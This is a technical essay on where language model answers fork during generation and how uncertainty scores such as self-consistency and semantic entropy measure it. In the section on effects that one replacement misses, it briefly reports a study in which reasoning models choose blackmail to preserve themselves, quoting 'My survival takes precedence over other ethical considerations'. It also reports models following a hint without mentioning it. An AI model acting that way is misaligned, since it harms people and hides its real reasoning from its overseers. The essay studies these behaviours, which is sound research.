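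This limits how often large reversals can happen. If an answer now has a probability of 0.1, at most one in nine sampled continuations can ever raise it to 0.9, because one ninth of 0.9 is already 0.1.

The rule applies to tokens sampled from the model's own distribution. It fails under greedy decoding, which writes "2024" every time, so the probability of "King Charles" always rises. It also fails for traces that a researcher has selected by their ending. A correct trace that starts with a 30% chance of success must reach 100% by the end, so the rise itself is expected. An experiment can show whether the rise happens gradually or at one token.

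### Forking Paths Analysis

Bigelow and colleagues built their method, Forking Paths Analysis, to estimate the outcome distribution at every token of a response. It works as follows.

1. The model writes one response by greedy decoding, the base path. The software records the most probable alternatives at each step.
2. At each step, the software takes every token with a probability of at least 5%, up to ten of them, including the one on the base path. It appends each to the text so far and samples 30 rollouts.
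3. A second language model reads each rollout and extracts the final answer.
4. The answers after token w form a histogram, which estimates o(a | w). Averaging these histograms, with the token probabilities as weights, gives o(a).
5. Two statistical analyses then search the results for forks.

The 5% threshold reduces computation but can miss alternatives. In the long-tailed distribution from the previous section, where one token had a probability of 0.7 and thirty others had 0.01 each, the method would test none of the alternatives.

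The main analysis, change-point detection, tests for sudden shifts along the base path. It reduces each outcome distribution to one number, its distance from the outcome distribution at the start (the square root of the summed squared differences). A Bayesian model then fits straight line segments to this series and estimates the probability of a break at each token. Bigelow and colleagues count a response as having a change point if the model's odds of one or more breaks, versus none, are at least nine to one.

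Reducing the outcome distribution to its distance from the starting distribution can hide a fork. Suppose that three answers start out equally likely, that one later becomes certain, and that a token then makes a different one certain instead. The distance from the start is 0.82 both before and after that token, so the switch does not appear in the series of distances. The detector also produced false alarms when the outcome distribution barely changed. To counter these, Bigelow and colleagues added a little noise to the series and tuned a setting by hand.

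Survival analysis is based on the tokens the model did not write. The hazard at each step is the total probability of the alternative tokens whose outcome distributions differ from the base token's by more than a threshold, usually 0.6. With two possible answers, this means a shift of at least 42 percentage points. The survival rate, calculated from the hazards of all steps so far, is the probability of passing those steps without drawing such a token.

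The two analyses can disagree about the same token. If an alternative token with 5% probability leads to another answer and the base token does not, writing the base token raises the probability of the base answer only from 0.95 to 1. That shift is barely detectable as a change point, but survival analysis gives the token a hazard of 0.05. Across responses, Bigelow and colleagues found practically no correlation between the number of change points and the survival rate.

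### Robin Tunney and Mia Sara

They applied the method to a text-completion version of GPT-3.5, with a prompt to think step by step. Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash extracted the answers. One question, from HotpotQA, a set in which each answer depends on a chain of facts, was about an American actress born on June 19, 1972. The correct answer was Robin Tunney.

For the first 33 tokens of the base path, the outcome distribution hardly changed, and Tunney was the most likely answer at roughly 40%. At token 34, where the response first names the actress, the model wrote "Mia", and nearly all rollouts from that point on ended in Mia Sara. Rollouts with "Robin" in the same place had a completely different set of outcomes. Sara's birthday is June 19, but she was born in 1967. In its next step, the model also said she was in a film she did not appear in. This second error had little effect on the outcome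 distribution because the answer was already settled.

Greedy decoding can lead away from the most likely answer because several less probable tokens can lead to the same answer. With invented numbers, suppose that "Mia" has a probability of 0.4, "Robin" 0.3 and "the" 0.3, and that both "Robin" and "the" lead to Tunney. Tunney is then the more likely answer, at 0.6, but greedy decoding picks "Mia" because it is the most probable single token.

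Bigelow and colleagues also tried three simpler measures on this question. Tunney was again the most common answer among 300 complete responses sampled from the start. When they added "Therefore, the answer is" to the finished base path, the next-token probability of Sara was almost 100%. They got almost the same figure when they asked the model for its confidence as a percentage.

Some forks occurred where a reader would expect them. In a physics question, the model had just written an equation whose value is 8.9, the correct option. It then gave the digit "9" a probability of 54% and "8" a probability of 29%, and continued with 9.8. Other forks were harder to explain. In a school maths problem, an opening bracket after "weekly consumption" made $3,528 the most likely answer, while "by" made it $504. The correct answer, 21, had been the most likely at the start. In their conference abstract,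 Bigelow and colleagues also mention a space in place of a colon.

### How common forks were

The study used 30 questions from each of seven tasks. Sampling for one base path took about a million tokens and cost about $2, and the whole study cost about $500.

| Task | What the model does | Responses with a change point | Mean survival rate at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| CoinFlip | Tracks whether a coin is still heads up | 0% | 0.20 |
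| StoryCloze | Writes a story with one of two endings | 7% | 0.27 |
| GSM8k | Solves school maths problems | 27% | 0.18 |
| AQuA | Solves multiple-choice maths problems | 30% | 0.33 |
| HotpotQA | Combines several facts | 32% | 0.26 |
| MMLU | Answers exam questions in many subjects | 43% | 0.13 |
| LastLetter | Joins the last letters of four names | 63% | 0.30 |

With 30 questions per task, these percentages are rough. The 95% interval is about 14% to 44% for GSM8k and 27% to 61% for MMLU, so the order of the middle tasks could easily change in a larger sample. The difference between CoinFlip and LastLetter is much too large to be chance.

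Some change points occur only because the model has started writing its answer, not because its reasoning has turned. On LastLetter, the outcome distribution often stayed uncertain until the model began to write the answer, then collapsed because the tokens that spell out the answer also settle it. On GSM8k, AQuA and HotpotQA, most change points came in the middle of the response, which is better evidence that an intermediate step decided the result. On HotpotQA, however, the model used to extract answers sometimes counted two wordings of one answer as separate outcomes. Across the tasks, most responses without a change point stayed confident in one outcome throughout. Gradual drift from one outcome distribution to another was more common in StoryCloze than in the other tasks.

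Bigelow and colleagues conclude from the low survival rates that uncertainty estimates based on a single response may be very unstable, but a survival rate of 0.20 can occur even when far fewer than 80% of sampled responses reach another answer. Suppose that each of 100 steps along the base path has a 1% chance of a token that changes the answer, a 49% chance of a harmless rewording after which the answer can no longer change, and a 50% chance of staying on the path. The survival rate is 0.99 to the power of 100, or about 0.37. Yet only about 2% of sampled responses would reach another answer, because most leave the base path through a harmless rewording within a few tokens. This could be why CoinFlip has a low survival rate even though its outcome distributions barely change. The outcome distribution at the start gives the chance that a fresh response ends in another answer.

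### Two formulas that need correcting

The paper's formula for the outcome distribution multiplies each rollout by its probability, which would be right if the sum ran once over every possible continuation. But sampling already produces probable continuations more often, so this counts their probability twice. The correct estimate of o(a | w) is the share of rollouts that end in a.

The bias can be large. Suppose one wording with a probability of 0.4 leads to answer A, and sixty wordings with a probability of 0.01 each lead to B. The true outcome distribution is 40% A and 60% B, so of 30 rollouts, about 12 will end in A and 18 in B. If each rollout is then weighted by its probability again, A gets 12 × 0.4 = 4.8 and B gets 18 × 0.01 = 0.18, so A appears to have 96%. Sampling more rollouts does not remove the bias. The probabilities of rollouts a hundred tokens long can differ by many orders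 of magnitude, so one rollout could dominate a histogram, and two harmless synonyms could look like a fork.

The damage from the extra weighting seems limited. In Bigelow and colleagues' examples, the outcome distribution at the first token matches the histogram of 300 complete responses, which the paper does not describe as weighted. *Forking Fast*, a follow-up by Bigelow, Zur and colleagues (2026), analyses the answers after each token as plain counts, although its method description still mentions the probability of the continuation. It again finds long stable stretches and sharp forks, so the existence of forks does not depend on the extra weighting. The exact figures in the table might depend on it, and recalculating them with plain counts would show whether they do.

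The survival formula is wrong as printed. With h for the hazard at each step, the paper gives

S(t) = 1 − h(1) × h(2) × … × h(t)

while the standard formula is

S(t) = [1 − h(1)] × [1 − h(2)] × … × [1 − h(t)]

If the hazard is 0.1 at each of three steps, the standard formula gives survival rates of 0.90, 0.81 and 0.73. The printed formula gives 0.90, 0.99 and 0.999, so survival would rise as hazards accumulate. A single step with no hazard would set survival to 1 for the rest of the response. But the curves in the paper fall, and its mean rates of 0.13 to 0.33 could hardly come from the printed formula. The printed formula is most likely a misprint, and the code probably uses the standard one.

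### How much of a token's entropy concerns the answer

Token entropy is high whenever several tokens are likely, whether or not they lead to different answers. The outcome distribution can separate the two cases exactly.

Write W for the next token and A for the final answer, and H for entropy. The uncertainty about both together is the same whichever is revealed first:

H(W) + H(A | W) = H(A) + H(W | A)

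Here H(A | W) is the average entropy of the answer after the token is known, and H(W | A) is the average entropy of the token for someone who already knows the answer. Moving one term across gives

H(W) = [H(A) − H(A | W)] + H(W | A)

The term in brackets is the mutual information between token and answer, meaning the average number of bits by which seeing the token reduces uncertainty about the answer. The last term is variation that leaves the answer alone. (The algebra is the same as in TokUR's split between total, aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty, with tokens in place of altered models.)

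The table compares three choices, all in bits.

| | Two synonyms, 50/50 | Two answers, 90/10 | "2024" or "2021", 60/40 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token entropy | 1.00 | 0.47 | 0.97 |
| Information about the answer | 0 | 0.47 | 0.83 |
| Variation that leaves the answer alone | 1.00 | 0 | 0.14 |

The choice between synonyms has more than twice the entropy of the 90/10 choice, but it gives no information about the answer. In the 90/10 choice, the two tokens lead with certainty to different answers, so all 0.47 bits concern the answer. In the head-of-state example, only part of the year's entropy concerns the answer, because either year leaves a 2% chance of the other monarch.

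The average information a step gives about the final answer cannot exceed its token entropy, so a step with very low entropy gives little on average. But a rare token can still change the answer when it occurs. If a token with a probability of 0.01 is the only way to reach a different answer, the step gives just 0.08 bits on average, but drawing that token gives 6.6 bits.

The information that successive tokens give about the answer also adds up. If the complete text fixes the answer, the total, averaged over possible responses, equals the entropy of the answer at the start. For a question with four options, that is at most 2 bits. A 200-token response with an average entropy of 0.5 bits per token has 100 bits in all, so at least 98 must be variation that doesn't change the answer. Most of the uncertainty in a long response therefore cannot be about its conclusion. The tokens with the highest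 entropy may still be the best places to look for forks, but that is an empirical question, covered in a later section.

### Noise, and what wider spacing loses

An outcome distribution estimated from 30 rollouts has a standard error of up to 9 percentage points for each token tested, so a graph of the estimates will fluctuate even where the true distribution doesn't change. Noise is a bigger problem for estimates of information because it biases them upward. If two synonyms lead to the same even split between two answers, the choice between them gives no information about the answer, but an estimate from 30 rollouts after each will be about 0.012 bits on average. Over 200 such steps, this error adds up to 2.4 bits, which is more than the one bit of uncertainty there was about the answer.

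In *Forking Fast*, Bigelow and colleagues measured how much of the movement is noise. They sampled 1,000 rollouts for each probable token at every step on two questions, and 200 on a set of 100 MMLU questions. With Llama-3-8B-Instruct they resampled at each token, and with a small reasoning model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, at each sentence. The main dataset took 1.77 billion tokens. (An AI agent, Silico, carried out the research under human direction.)

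Most of the jitter disappeared as the number of rollouts grew. The difference between independent batches shrank almost exactly in proportion to the inverse square root of the batch size, as expected from random sampling alone. The smoother curves had long stretches that stayed flat or drifted slowly, with sharp changes at a few points. The large forks were therefore real, but the apparent sensitivity to every token was mostly an artefact of small samples.

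Since neighbouring tokens usually have almost the same outcome distribution, they can share rollouts. Bigelow and colleagues first search for abrupt changes, then average the counts of nearby tokens, but not across a change. When they tested every fourth token, 30 rollouts with this smoothing were about as accurate as 100 without it. Most of the gain comes where the outcome distribution changes little. The gain disappears near large forks, and smoothing is slightly less accurate than raw counts near the largest ones.

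Testing tokens at wider intervals carries a similar risk. Close to forks, with 30 rollouts and smoothing, testing every fourth token gave an average error of 0.067, compared with 0.094 for every eighth and 0.159 for every sixteenth. At still wider intervals, the error levelled off near 0.16, a sign that the analysis had missed the fork. The error is half the sum of the absolute differences between two distributions, so it ranges from 0 to 1. These figures come from multiple-choice questions and two 8-billion-parameter models, with continuations of at most 400 tokens for Llama and 1,536 for the reasoning model.

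### Resampling a reasoning trace

Reasoning models require much more computation because a longer trace has more points to test and longer rollouts from each point. The number of sampled tokens therefore grows roughly with the square of the trace's length. For a trace of 4,200 tokens, 30 rollouts at each token would need about 265 million tokens if the average rollout is half as long as the trace. Testing alternative tokens would add to that total.

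A LessWrong post, *token level forking paths in reasoning traces some examples*, measures the effect of individual tokens in three hand-picked traces from Qwen3-VL-30B-A3B-Thinking, an open reasoning model. Each trace correctly answered a question from MMLU-Pro. The author truncated the trace after each token and sampled 20 rollouts from each point.

In an anatomy question, the success rate rose from about 30% to about 80% when the model wrote "anterior", the start of the correct fact. That token had a probability of 14%. If the sampler chose it at that rate, the other tokens must have led to success about 22% of the time, since 0.14 × 0.80 + 0.86 × 0.22 = 0.30. The model could produce the fact but usually wrote something else at that point. In another trace, success rose from about 30% to between 80% and 100% when the model wrote "Option H", before it had reasoned much about that option.

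With 20 rollouts the standard error is around 10 percentage points, so a single jump would be weak evidence, but these rises persisted over many tokens. The author does not claim to be rigorous. All three traces were also chosen partly because they were interesting, so they show that sharp forks occur in reasoning models but not how often they occur.

In *Thought Anchors*, Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025) resampled by sentence instead. They used one correct and one incorrect trace from DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B for each of ten competition maths problems that the model solved between 25% and 75% of the time. The traces averaged 144 sentences and 4,208 tokens. At 100 rollouts per sentence, a trace of average length needs about 14,400 rollouts, or roughly 30 million tokens on the same assumption as before.

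One method measures a sentence's importance by comparing the answers from rollouts that keep it with the answers from rollouts that begin with a different sentence in its place. The importance is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two distributions of answers. The method discards replacements that mean nearly the same thing as the original, using a standard measure of sentence similarity. Without this filter, a sentence that the model almost always rewords would look unimportant merely because its replacements served the same purpose.

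Sentences in which the model planned or expressed doubt, including those in which it went back on an earlier step, had more effect than calculations or recalled facts. One problem asked how many binary digits the base-16 number 66666 has. The model first reasoned that five digits of four bits each make 20, overlooking the leading zero in the binary form of the first 6. Its chance of reaching the correct answer, 19, fell over sentences 6 to 12, then rose steeply at sentence 13, where it decided to convert the number to decimal and then to binary.

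To avoid generating the rest of the rollout, many researchers interrupt the trace and force the model to answer immediately, but this test would have missed the effect of sentence 13. After that sentence the model had a good plan but had not carried it out, so a forced answer was still wrong. The test makes the calculations appear most important, although the plan had largely determined that they would follow. *Beyond the Commitment Boundary* (2026) uses such early exits on three model families and finds that the probability of the final answer typically jumps after a single step, then holds steady through further checking. Forced answers identify the step at which the model can first give the answer, which may come well after the fork that made that answer likely.

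Resampling by sentence does not show where in the sentence the fork occurs, and sentences here average about 29 tokens. It preserves the average effect, because the information in a sentence is the sum of the information from its tokens, but on a particular trace two opposite shifts within one sentence can cancel. Bogdan and colleagues also warn that the filtered estimate becomes unreliable when fewer than about ten of the 100 replacements differ in meaning, which happens most often for sentences that the context almost determines.

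### Effects that one replacement does not capture

A model can also bring a deleted idea back a few sentences later. In *Thought Branches*, Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) therefore resample until the idea is absent from the whole trace, and only then compare answers. They also count the attempts needed.

They applied this to a test scenario in which four reasoning models sometimes choose blackmail. When they replaced each sentence only once, all kinds of sentence looked about equally important. Fully removing sentences showed that statements of a plan mattered more, while declarations such as "My survival takes precedence over other ethical considerations" had almost no effect on the decision.

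The effect also depends on where the replacement comes from. When Macar and colleagues inserted sentences written by hand or copied from another trace, the rate of blackmail changed very little, and the models often ignored or soon overrode those sentences. Sentences with a similar meaning that the model itself had generated at that point had much larger effects, in some cases eliminating blackmail entirely. This supports the restriction to probable alternatives in Forking Paths Analysis, since experiments with implausible text can understate the effect of plausible text.

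Some influences on the final answer are spread across many sentences, with no single fork. Macar and colleagues gave a model 40 multiple-choice questions with a hint towards a wrong answer, and for each question selected one trace in which the model followed the hint without mentioning it. They then copied the first sentence of the trace into a prompt without the hint, then the first two, and so on, sampling 100 answers each time. The share of hinted answers usually rose gradually as they copied more sentences. Many slightly biased sentences together produced the wrong answer, and replacing any one of them would have changed little. Many StoryCloze responses drift slowly in a similar way.

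### Points of no return

In a wrong trace, a natural token to look for is the one after which the model no longer recovers. In *Critical Tokens Matter*, Lin, Liang and colleagues (2024) sampled 64 rollouts after each token of incorrect solutions by Llama-3-8B, a base model. They define the critical token as the first one after which no rollout reaches the correct answer, provided that fewer than 5% do so after every later token. They found such a token in all 100 MATH traces and in 99 of 100 GSM8K traces.

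That near-perfect record is weak evidence of sharp forks. Every wrong trace must end with no chance of success, so some token will nearly always meet the definition, even if the chance had already fallen gradually from 30% to 10% to 3%. Zero successes in 64 attempts is also compatible with a true success rate of up to about 4.6%.

The replacement test is more informative, and it shows that a large part of the loss happens at one token. When Lin and colleagues barred the critical token and let the model choose another, about 30% of single attempts succeeded. In more than 90% of the traces, at least one of 64 attempts succeeded. In one example, the model always failed after "owed" but often reached the correct answer after "paid".

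The critical token differed from the token that human annotators had marked as the error in 65% of the GSM8K traces and 87% of the MATH traces. In MATH, it came earlier in 56 traces, where the solution was already lost before anything visibly false appeared, and later in 31, where the model could still have recovered for a while after its error. Searching for the first wrong step is therefore different from searching for forks.

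Several groups have used such tokens as training data and found them without full resampling, which would take too much computation. Lin and colleagues train one copy of a model on correct solutions and another on incorrect ones, then look for tokens to which only the second assigns high probability. On GSM8K this takes 0.002% of the computation that rollouts require. *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning via Selective Critical Token Fine-Tuning* (2025) starts from correct solutions and generates one greedy continuation for each alternative token. If all of them fail, it marks the original token as critical. A single continuation is not enough to estimate a probability, so this test cannot distinguish an alternative that succeeds 45% of the time from one that never succeeds if the greedy continuation fails for both.

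Microsoft's *Phi-4 Technical Report* (2024) describes a binary search for tokens that sharply change the chance of success. The search divides the response and focuses on parts where that chance differs between the start and the end, so it doesn't have to test most tokens. It is certain to find every such token only if the success rate moves almost steadily in one direction. If one token raises the rate from 50% to 90% and a later one returns it to 50%, the rate is the same at both ends of the passage, and the search can miss both tokens. The dip and recovery in the binary-digits problem show that the success rate does not always move in one direction in real traces.

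Predicting the outcome distribution from the model's activations would avoid rollouts altogether, and a later section examines how well that works.

A trace can fork sharply even when the text before the fork was not needed to reach the answer. *It's the Problem, Not the Path* (2026) compares continuing from a point in a trace with starting the problem afresh, counting the tokens spent on both. In 177 of 178 cases, a fresh start with the same total token budget could match the value of every point in the trace. Continuing from part of a good trace mostly saved tokens. In the head-of-state example, once the model has written "2021", its response is very likely to end in the wrong monarch, but a new attempt still has a 60% chance of ending in the right one. The difficulty of the problem largely determines whether the model can reach a correct answer, while forks explain how a particular response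 came to its answer.

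## What do scores for a whole answer miss?

Resampling at every step takes too much computation for everyday use, and someone deciding whether to trust an answer may want only one number. Some whole-answer scores combine the token probabilities of a single response, while others compare several responses to the same prompt.

### Adding and averaging

For a response of n tokens, let p(t) be the probability of the token written at step t, and H(t) the token entropy at that step. Three common scores are

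Total log probability = Σ log p(t)

Length-normalised log probability = (1/n) × Σ log p(t)

Mean entropy = (1/n) × Σ H(t)

Exponentiating the length-normalised log probability gives the geometric mean of the token probabilities, which is the n-th root described in the first section.

Suppose a reasoning trace has 400 tokens, each with a probability of 0.99. In a second version, one token has a probability of 0.5 instead, as if the model had been equally likely to write "2024" or "2021" there. The table also includes a longer trace with no such choice. Entropy is calculated as if a single alternative token had all the remaining probability at each step.

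| | 400 tokens at 0.99 | 399 at 0.99, one at 0.5 | 468 tokens at 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total surprisal (minus total log probability) | 5.80 bits | 6.79 bits | 6.79 bits |
| Geometric mean probability | 0.990 | 0.988 | 0.990 |
| Mean entropy | 0.081 bits | 0.083 bits | 0.083 − 0.002 = 0.081 bits |
| Lowest token probability | 0.99 | 0.50 | 0.99 |

Averaging hides the 50/50 choice almost completely. The choice lowers the geometric mean only from 0.990 to 0.988, the same score as a trace in which every token had a probability of 0.988. Adding instead of averaging counts the choice in full, as 1 bit, which is as much as 69 routine tokens. But a trace without the choice would have the same total if it were 68 tokens longer. In a trace of 4,000 tokens, a 2% difference in length would change the total more than the choice does.

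The lowest token probability does reveal the even split, but like every formula based only on probabilities, it can't show whether the split mattered to the answer. A sum over a long response mixes the bit or two that concern the answer with all the other variation, and nothing can separate them afterward.

### Length bias

Gupta, Narasimhan and colleagues (2024), in *Language Model Cascades*, studied how these formulas work in practice. In a cascade, a small model answers first, and a rule determines which questions go on to a larger model. A good rule for classifiers, dating from 1970, is to pass a question on if the predicted class has a low probability. They extended this rule to generated text, using two sizes of Google's FLAN-T5.

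In French-to-English translation, the total log probability passed on too many long outputs, and the average passed on too many short ones. The average did this because the model was least certain of its early tokens, which make up a larger share of a short output. Favoring long outputs when passing them on was partly justified, since the longest translations often repeated a phrase over and over.

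As an alternative, they sorted the token probabilities in each output and took a quantile. The 0-quantile, which is the lowest probability, picked out repetitions and unknown characters. The 0.8-quantile is low only when most tokens are uncertain, and it tended to pick out short outputs. They also trained a small neural network on the quantiles, the sum and the average. The table shows each rule's improvement over passing on questions at random, measured as the percentage change in the area under a curve of quality against the share of questions passed on.

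| | Sum | Average | Lowest | 0.8-quantile | Trained rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI (does one sentence imply another?) | −2.6 | −0.3 | −2.0 | +7.3 | +10.4 |
| TriviaQA | −13.1 | +3.6 | −13.1 | +2.4 | +15.5 |
| TyDiQA, Swahili questions | +9.7 | −5.2 | +7.1 | −9.7 | +5.2 |
| French-to-English translation | +2.8 | −1.0 | +2.8 | +2.2 | +3.0 |

No fixed quantile worked everywhere. On 10 of 17 datasets, the trained rule was best or tied for best among the rules based on token probabilities, but the plain sum beat it in all three TyDiQA languages. So token-level detail helped on some tasks, once the rule had learned from labelled examples which detail to use.

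FLAN-T5 is old and its outputs were short, so we can learn little about reasoning models from the sizes of these effects. *UNCERTAINTY-LINE* (2025) still finds the bias, even in scores that are already divided by length. It proposes fitting a line that predicts the score from the length, then subtracting the predicted score from the actual one.

This correction can also remove useful information. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, tested eight open models and found that length alone predicted errors with AUROCs of 0.84 to 0.93 on MATH-500 and 0.52 to 0.80 across multiple-choice benchmarks. A score that depends on length can therefore work well on one kind of question and poorly on another. It can also appear to measure something other than length. For example, counting words such as "maybe" and "wait" gave an AUROC of 0.81 for Qwen3-8B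 on MATH-500, but 0.47 after a correction for length.

Grading mistakes can also make an uncertainty score look better than it is. A grader that measures word overlap with a short reference answer may mark some long, correct responses as wrong. A score that penalises length will then seem good at finding errors, even though some of the responses it flags are correct. Santilli, Goliński and colleagues (2025) prove in *Revisiting Uncertainty Quantification Evaluation in Language Models* that a bias shared by the score and the grader distorts AUROC rankings. Of the seven grading methods they tested, language models acting as judges had the least length bias. Althoubi avoids the problem by checking for an exact match with the reference number or option.

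### The probability of the final answer

If most of a trace says little about the answer, it seems natural to score only the answer's own tokens. For a prompt x, a reasoning trace r and an answer a, this gives

p(a | x, r) = product of the probabilities of the answer's tokens

Because r is to the right of the bar, the score is conditional on the tokens already generated, like the 98% certainty about the monarch's name in the head-of-state example. A trace usually states its result before the formal answer, so the last tokens often mostly copy that result. Their probability then approaches 1 however uncertain the earlier tokens were, as it did for Mia Sara in the previous section.

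Reasoning may even reverse the signal. Althoubi compared Qwen3 models with reasoning mode on and off, which keeps the model weights the same, and fitted a linear rule to six confidence signals. In the 8-billion-parameter model, the coefficient for the log probability of the answer tokens was +0.13 with reasoning off and −0.18 with it on. Althoubi interprets the log probability after reasoning as a measure of how firmly the reasoning trace has fixed the answer, which is a bad sign when the answer is wrong. But a coefficient shows only what a signal adds to the other five, so a negative one does not prove that the signal would rank answers backwards by itself. In the 32-billion-parameter model, the coefficient was also negative in both modes.

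### UQAC: averaging over reasoning paths

To find the model's probability for an answer before it starts reasoning, one has to average over everything it might write first. Li, Qiang and colleagues (2025), in *Language Model Uncertainty Quantification with Attention Chain*, write this as

p(a | x) = Σ p(a | x, r) × p(r | x)

where the sum runs over every possible reasoning trace r. This is the outcome distribution at the start of the response. Since nobody can enumerate all the traces, their method, UQAC, approximates the sum from a single one.

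1. Starting from the answer tokens, the software uses the model's attention weights to find up to three earlier tokens that most influenced them. It then looks for the tokens that influenced those, and continues back towards the prompt. The result is the attention chain.
2. It compares the model's outputs at each chain token with those at the answer tokens, and keeps the ten most similar at most.
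3. It replaces one chain token at a time with any alternative that has a probability above 1%, leaving the others unchanged. This typically gives about seven versions of the chain, including the original.
4. For each version, it multiplies the probabilities of the chain tokens and the answer tokens. The sum of these products is the confidence score.

The third step is a severe shortcut. If the model had written "2024" instead of "2021", it would probably have continued differently, perhaps with a sentence about the coronation of Charles. UQAC measures how well the old text and the old answer fit after the new word, without generating a new continuation, so it covers only traces very close to the original.

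Li and colleagues tested nine models with 1 to 9 billion parameters. The table gives the average AUROC and expected calibration error (ECE).

| | GSM8K AUROC | GSM8K ECE | MATH AUROC | MATH ECE | BIG-Bench Hard AUROC | BIG-Bench Hard ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of whole response | 0.667 | 0.500 | 0.790 | 0.500 | 0.636 | 0.453 |
| Probability of answer tokens | 0.607 | 0.484 | 0.739 | 0.437 | 0.661 | 0.381 |
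| 1 minus mean entropy | 0.618 | 0.332 | 0.693 | 0.353 | 0.594 | 0.335 |
| UQAC, original chain only | 0.607 | 0.280 | 0.680 | 0.216 | 0.651 | 0.221 |
| UQAC, summed over versions | 0.613 | 0.336 | 0.695 | 0.258 | 0.667 | 0.242 |
| Self-consistency, five samples | 0.664 | 0.289 | 0.795 | 0.158 | 0.795 | 0.316 |

UQAC is clearly better calibrated than the other scores that use one response, but it ranks answers hardly any better. Part of the calibration gain may come from the test. Li and colleagues balanced the data so that half the answers were right. On such data, scoring every answer near 0, or every answer near 1, gives an ECE of about 0.5, while scoring every answer 0.5 gives an ECE of 0, so any method that moves scores away from the extremes does well.

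The results also give little support to the averaging that motivates the method. Summing over versions raised AUROC by at most 0.016 compared with the original chain alone, and it made calibration worse on all three sets. The high AUROC for the whole response on the two maths sets comes from length, since wrong solutions were longer. Self-consistency ranked answers much better than UQAC on MATH and BIG-Bench Hard, at the cost of generating five responses. (The paper prints the same self-consistency AUROC and spread for both sets, which may be a copying slip.)

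### Agreement between complete answers

Self-consistency samples K complete responses and uses the share that give answer a as the confidence in it:

Confidence in a = (number of responses that answer a) / K

Each response follows its own trace, so this share directly estimates the sum over traces. With ten samples and a true probability of 0.6, the standard error is 0.15, and with five samples the share can take only six values.

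Counting works for numbers and option letters, but free text needs a way to recognise equivalent answers. Semantic entropy groups the sampled answers into clusters by meaning and computes

Semantic entropy = −Σ p(c) log₂ p(c)

where p(c) is the share of answers in cluster c. In the version that *The Confidence Manifold* (2026) uses, a second language model judges whether each of two answers implies the other, and the two share a cluster if both implications hold. Suppose ten samples contain "King Charles" three times, "Charles III" three times and "Queen Elizabeth" four times. The entropy over wordings is 1.57 bits, but the entropy over the two meanings is 0.97 bits.

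Semantic entropy measures how uncertain the model is about a question, so it doesn't depend on which answer the user received. Here it is 0.97 bits whether the response named Charles or Elizabeth, while self-consistency is 0.6 for one and 0.4 for the other.

Neither score shows where the uncertainty arose. A model might divide its probability between different years at the fifth token, or it might follow a sound plan but make an arithmetic error near the end in 40% of its attempts. Both cases can produce a 60/40 split between answers, but the first problem would be fixed by looking up the year and the second by rechecking the calculation.

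The scores also depend on the sampling temperature. At a temperature of 0.5, the share for Charles rises from 0.60 to 0.69, although the model itself has not changed. In *Improving Semantic Uncertainty Quantification in Language Model Question-Answering via Token-Level Temperature Scaling*, Lamb, Ivanova and colleagues (2026) found that commonly used fixed temperatures lead to overconfident scores. Choosing one temperature using a separate set of questions with known answers improved both calibration and discrimination. It also worked better than learning a different temperature for each token, a method they found overfits to filler words.

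Some versions of semantic entropy weight each sampled answer by its length-normalised probability. This counts probable answers twice, as with the weighted rollouts in the previous section, but it does little harm because length-normalised values differ much less than raw probabilities. *Embedding Semantic Entropy* (2026) reports results for Falcon-7B-Instruct on five question sets, where the AUROCs of the weighted and count-based versions differed by at most 0.013.

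Published comparisons disagree on whether semantic entropy outperforms token-based scores. On one dataset in *The Origins of Stochasticity* (2026), semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.81, against 0.69 for the probability of the whole response and 0.67 for mean entropy. *Walking Through Uncertainty* (2026) finds a similar advantage in models that process audio. But when Cao and colleagues tested Llama-3-8B on short factual questions, the plain probability of the answer beat semantic entropy on two of three sets. When an answer has only a few tokens and no reasoning before it, its probability already provides most of the information that resampling could.

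Reasoning makes the difference clearer. Althoubi found that the AUROC for the entropy of the answer tokens ranged from 0.39 to 0.80 across benchmarks within a single model. Entropy computed over eight sampled answers had an average AUROC between 0.83 and 0.88 for every model.

*Do small language models know what they don't know?* (2026) describes a small Qwen model that answered "D" to a multiple-choice question with a token entropy of 0.000 bits, but five samples gave D, A, B, D and C, a semantic entropy of 1.92 bits. The paper concludes that the model was sure of its token but unsure of its answer. However, the two figures cannot describe the same next-token distribution. If "D" had a probability of 0.999, all five samples would be "D" more than 99% of the time. Either the text before the answer varied between samples, or the two measurements used different settings. Only the first explanation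 would be evidence that the token probability hides uncertainty.

### Beam search instead of random samples

Random sampling is wasteful for short answers, because the same answer keeps coming up. Fadeeva, Goloburda and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Throw Away Your Beams*, found that 30–50% of samples were duplicates when answers had two to four tokens. They use beam search instead, which extends the M most probable partial texts at each step and keeps the best M results. This gives M different answers b₁, …, b_M with known probabilities. The uncertainty of the chosen answer y is

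U(y) = Σ w(i) × [1 − s(bᵢ, y)]

where s is the similarity in meaning between two answers, from 0 to 1, and w(i) is the probability of bᵢ divided by the total for all M.

Beam search biases the estimate by leaving out the less probable answers, while random sampling adds noise. Fadeeva and colleagues prove that beam search has a smaller expected squared error than sampling whenever the beams contain more than 1 − 1/(2√M) of the total probability, which is 84% for M = 10 beams. With a small Gemma model, only 23% of TriviaQA questions met this condition, but it is stricter than necessary, and beam search usually did better anyway.

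They measured performance with the prediction–rejection ratio, which is 0 for discarding answers at random and 1 for discarding the worst answers first. On average across six sets of short questions, beam search raised the ratio for the base version of Llama 3.1 8B from 0.51 to 0.54. Semantic entropy and the probability of the whole response both scored 0.41. With the instruction-tuned Gemma 3 4B, beam search raised the ratio from 0.21 to 0.25, but the probability of the whole response scored higher, at 0.29.

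The advantage over sampling disappeared at about seven tokens. Beams cannot meet the 84% condition for a long trace. If each of the 400 tokens in the most probable trace has a probability of 0.99, the whole trace has a probability of 0.018, so ten beams could contain at most 18% of the total probability. Those beams might also follow the same line of reasoning and differ only in wording.

### When every sample repeats the mistake

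If a model gives the same wrong answer every time, self-consistency is 1 and semantic entropy is 0. More samples only give a more precise estimate of how likely the model is to give each answer.

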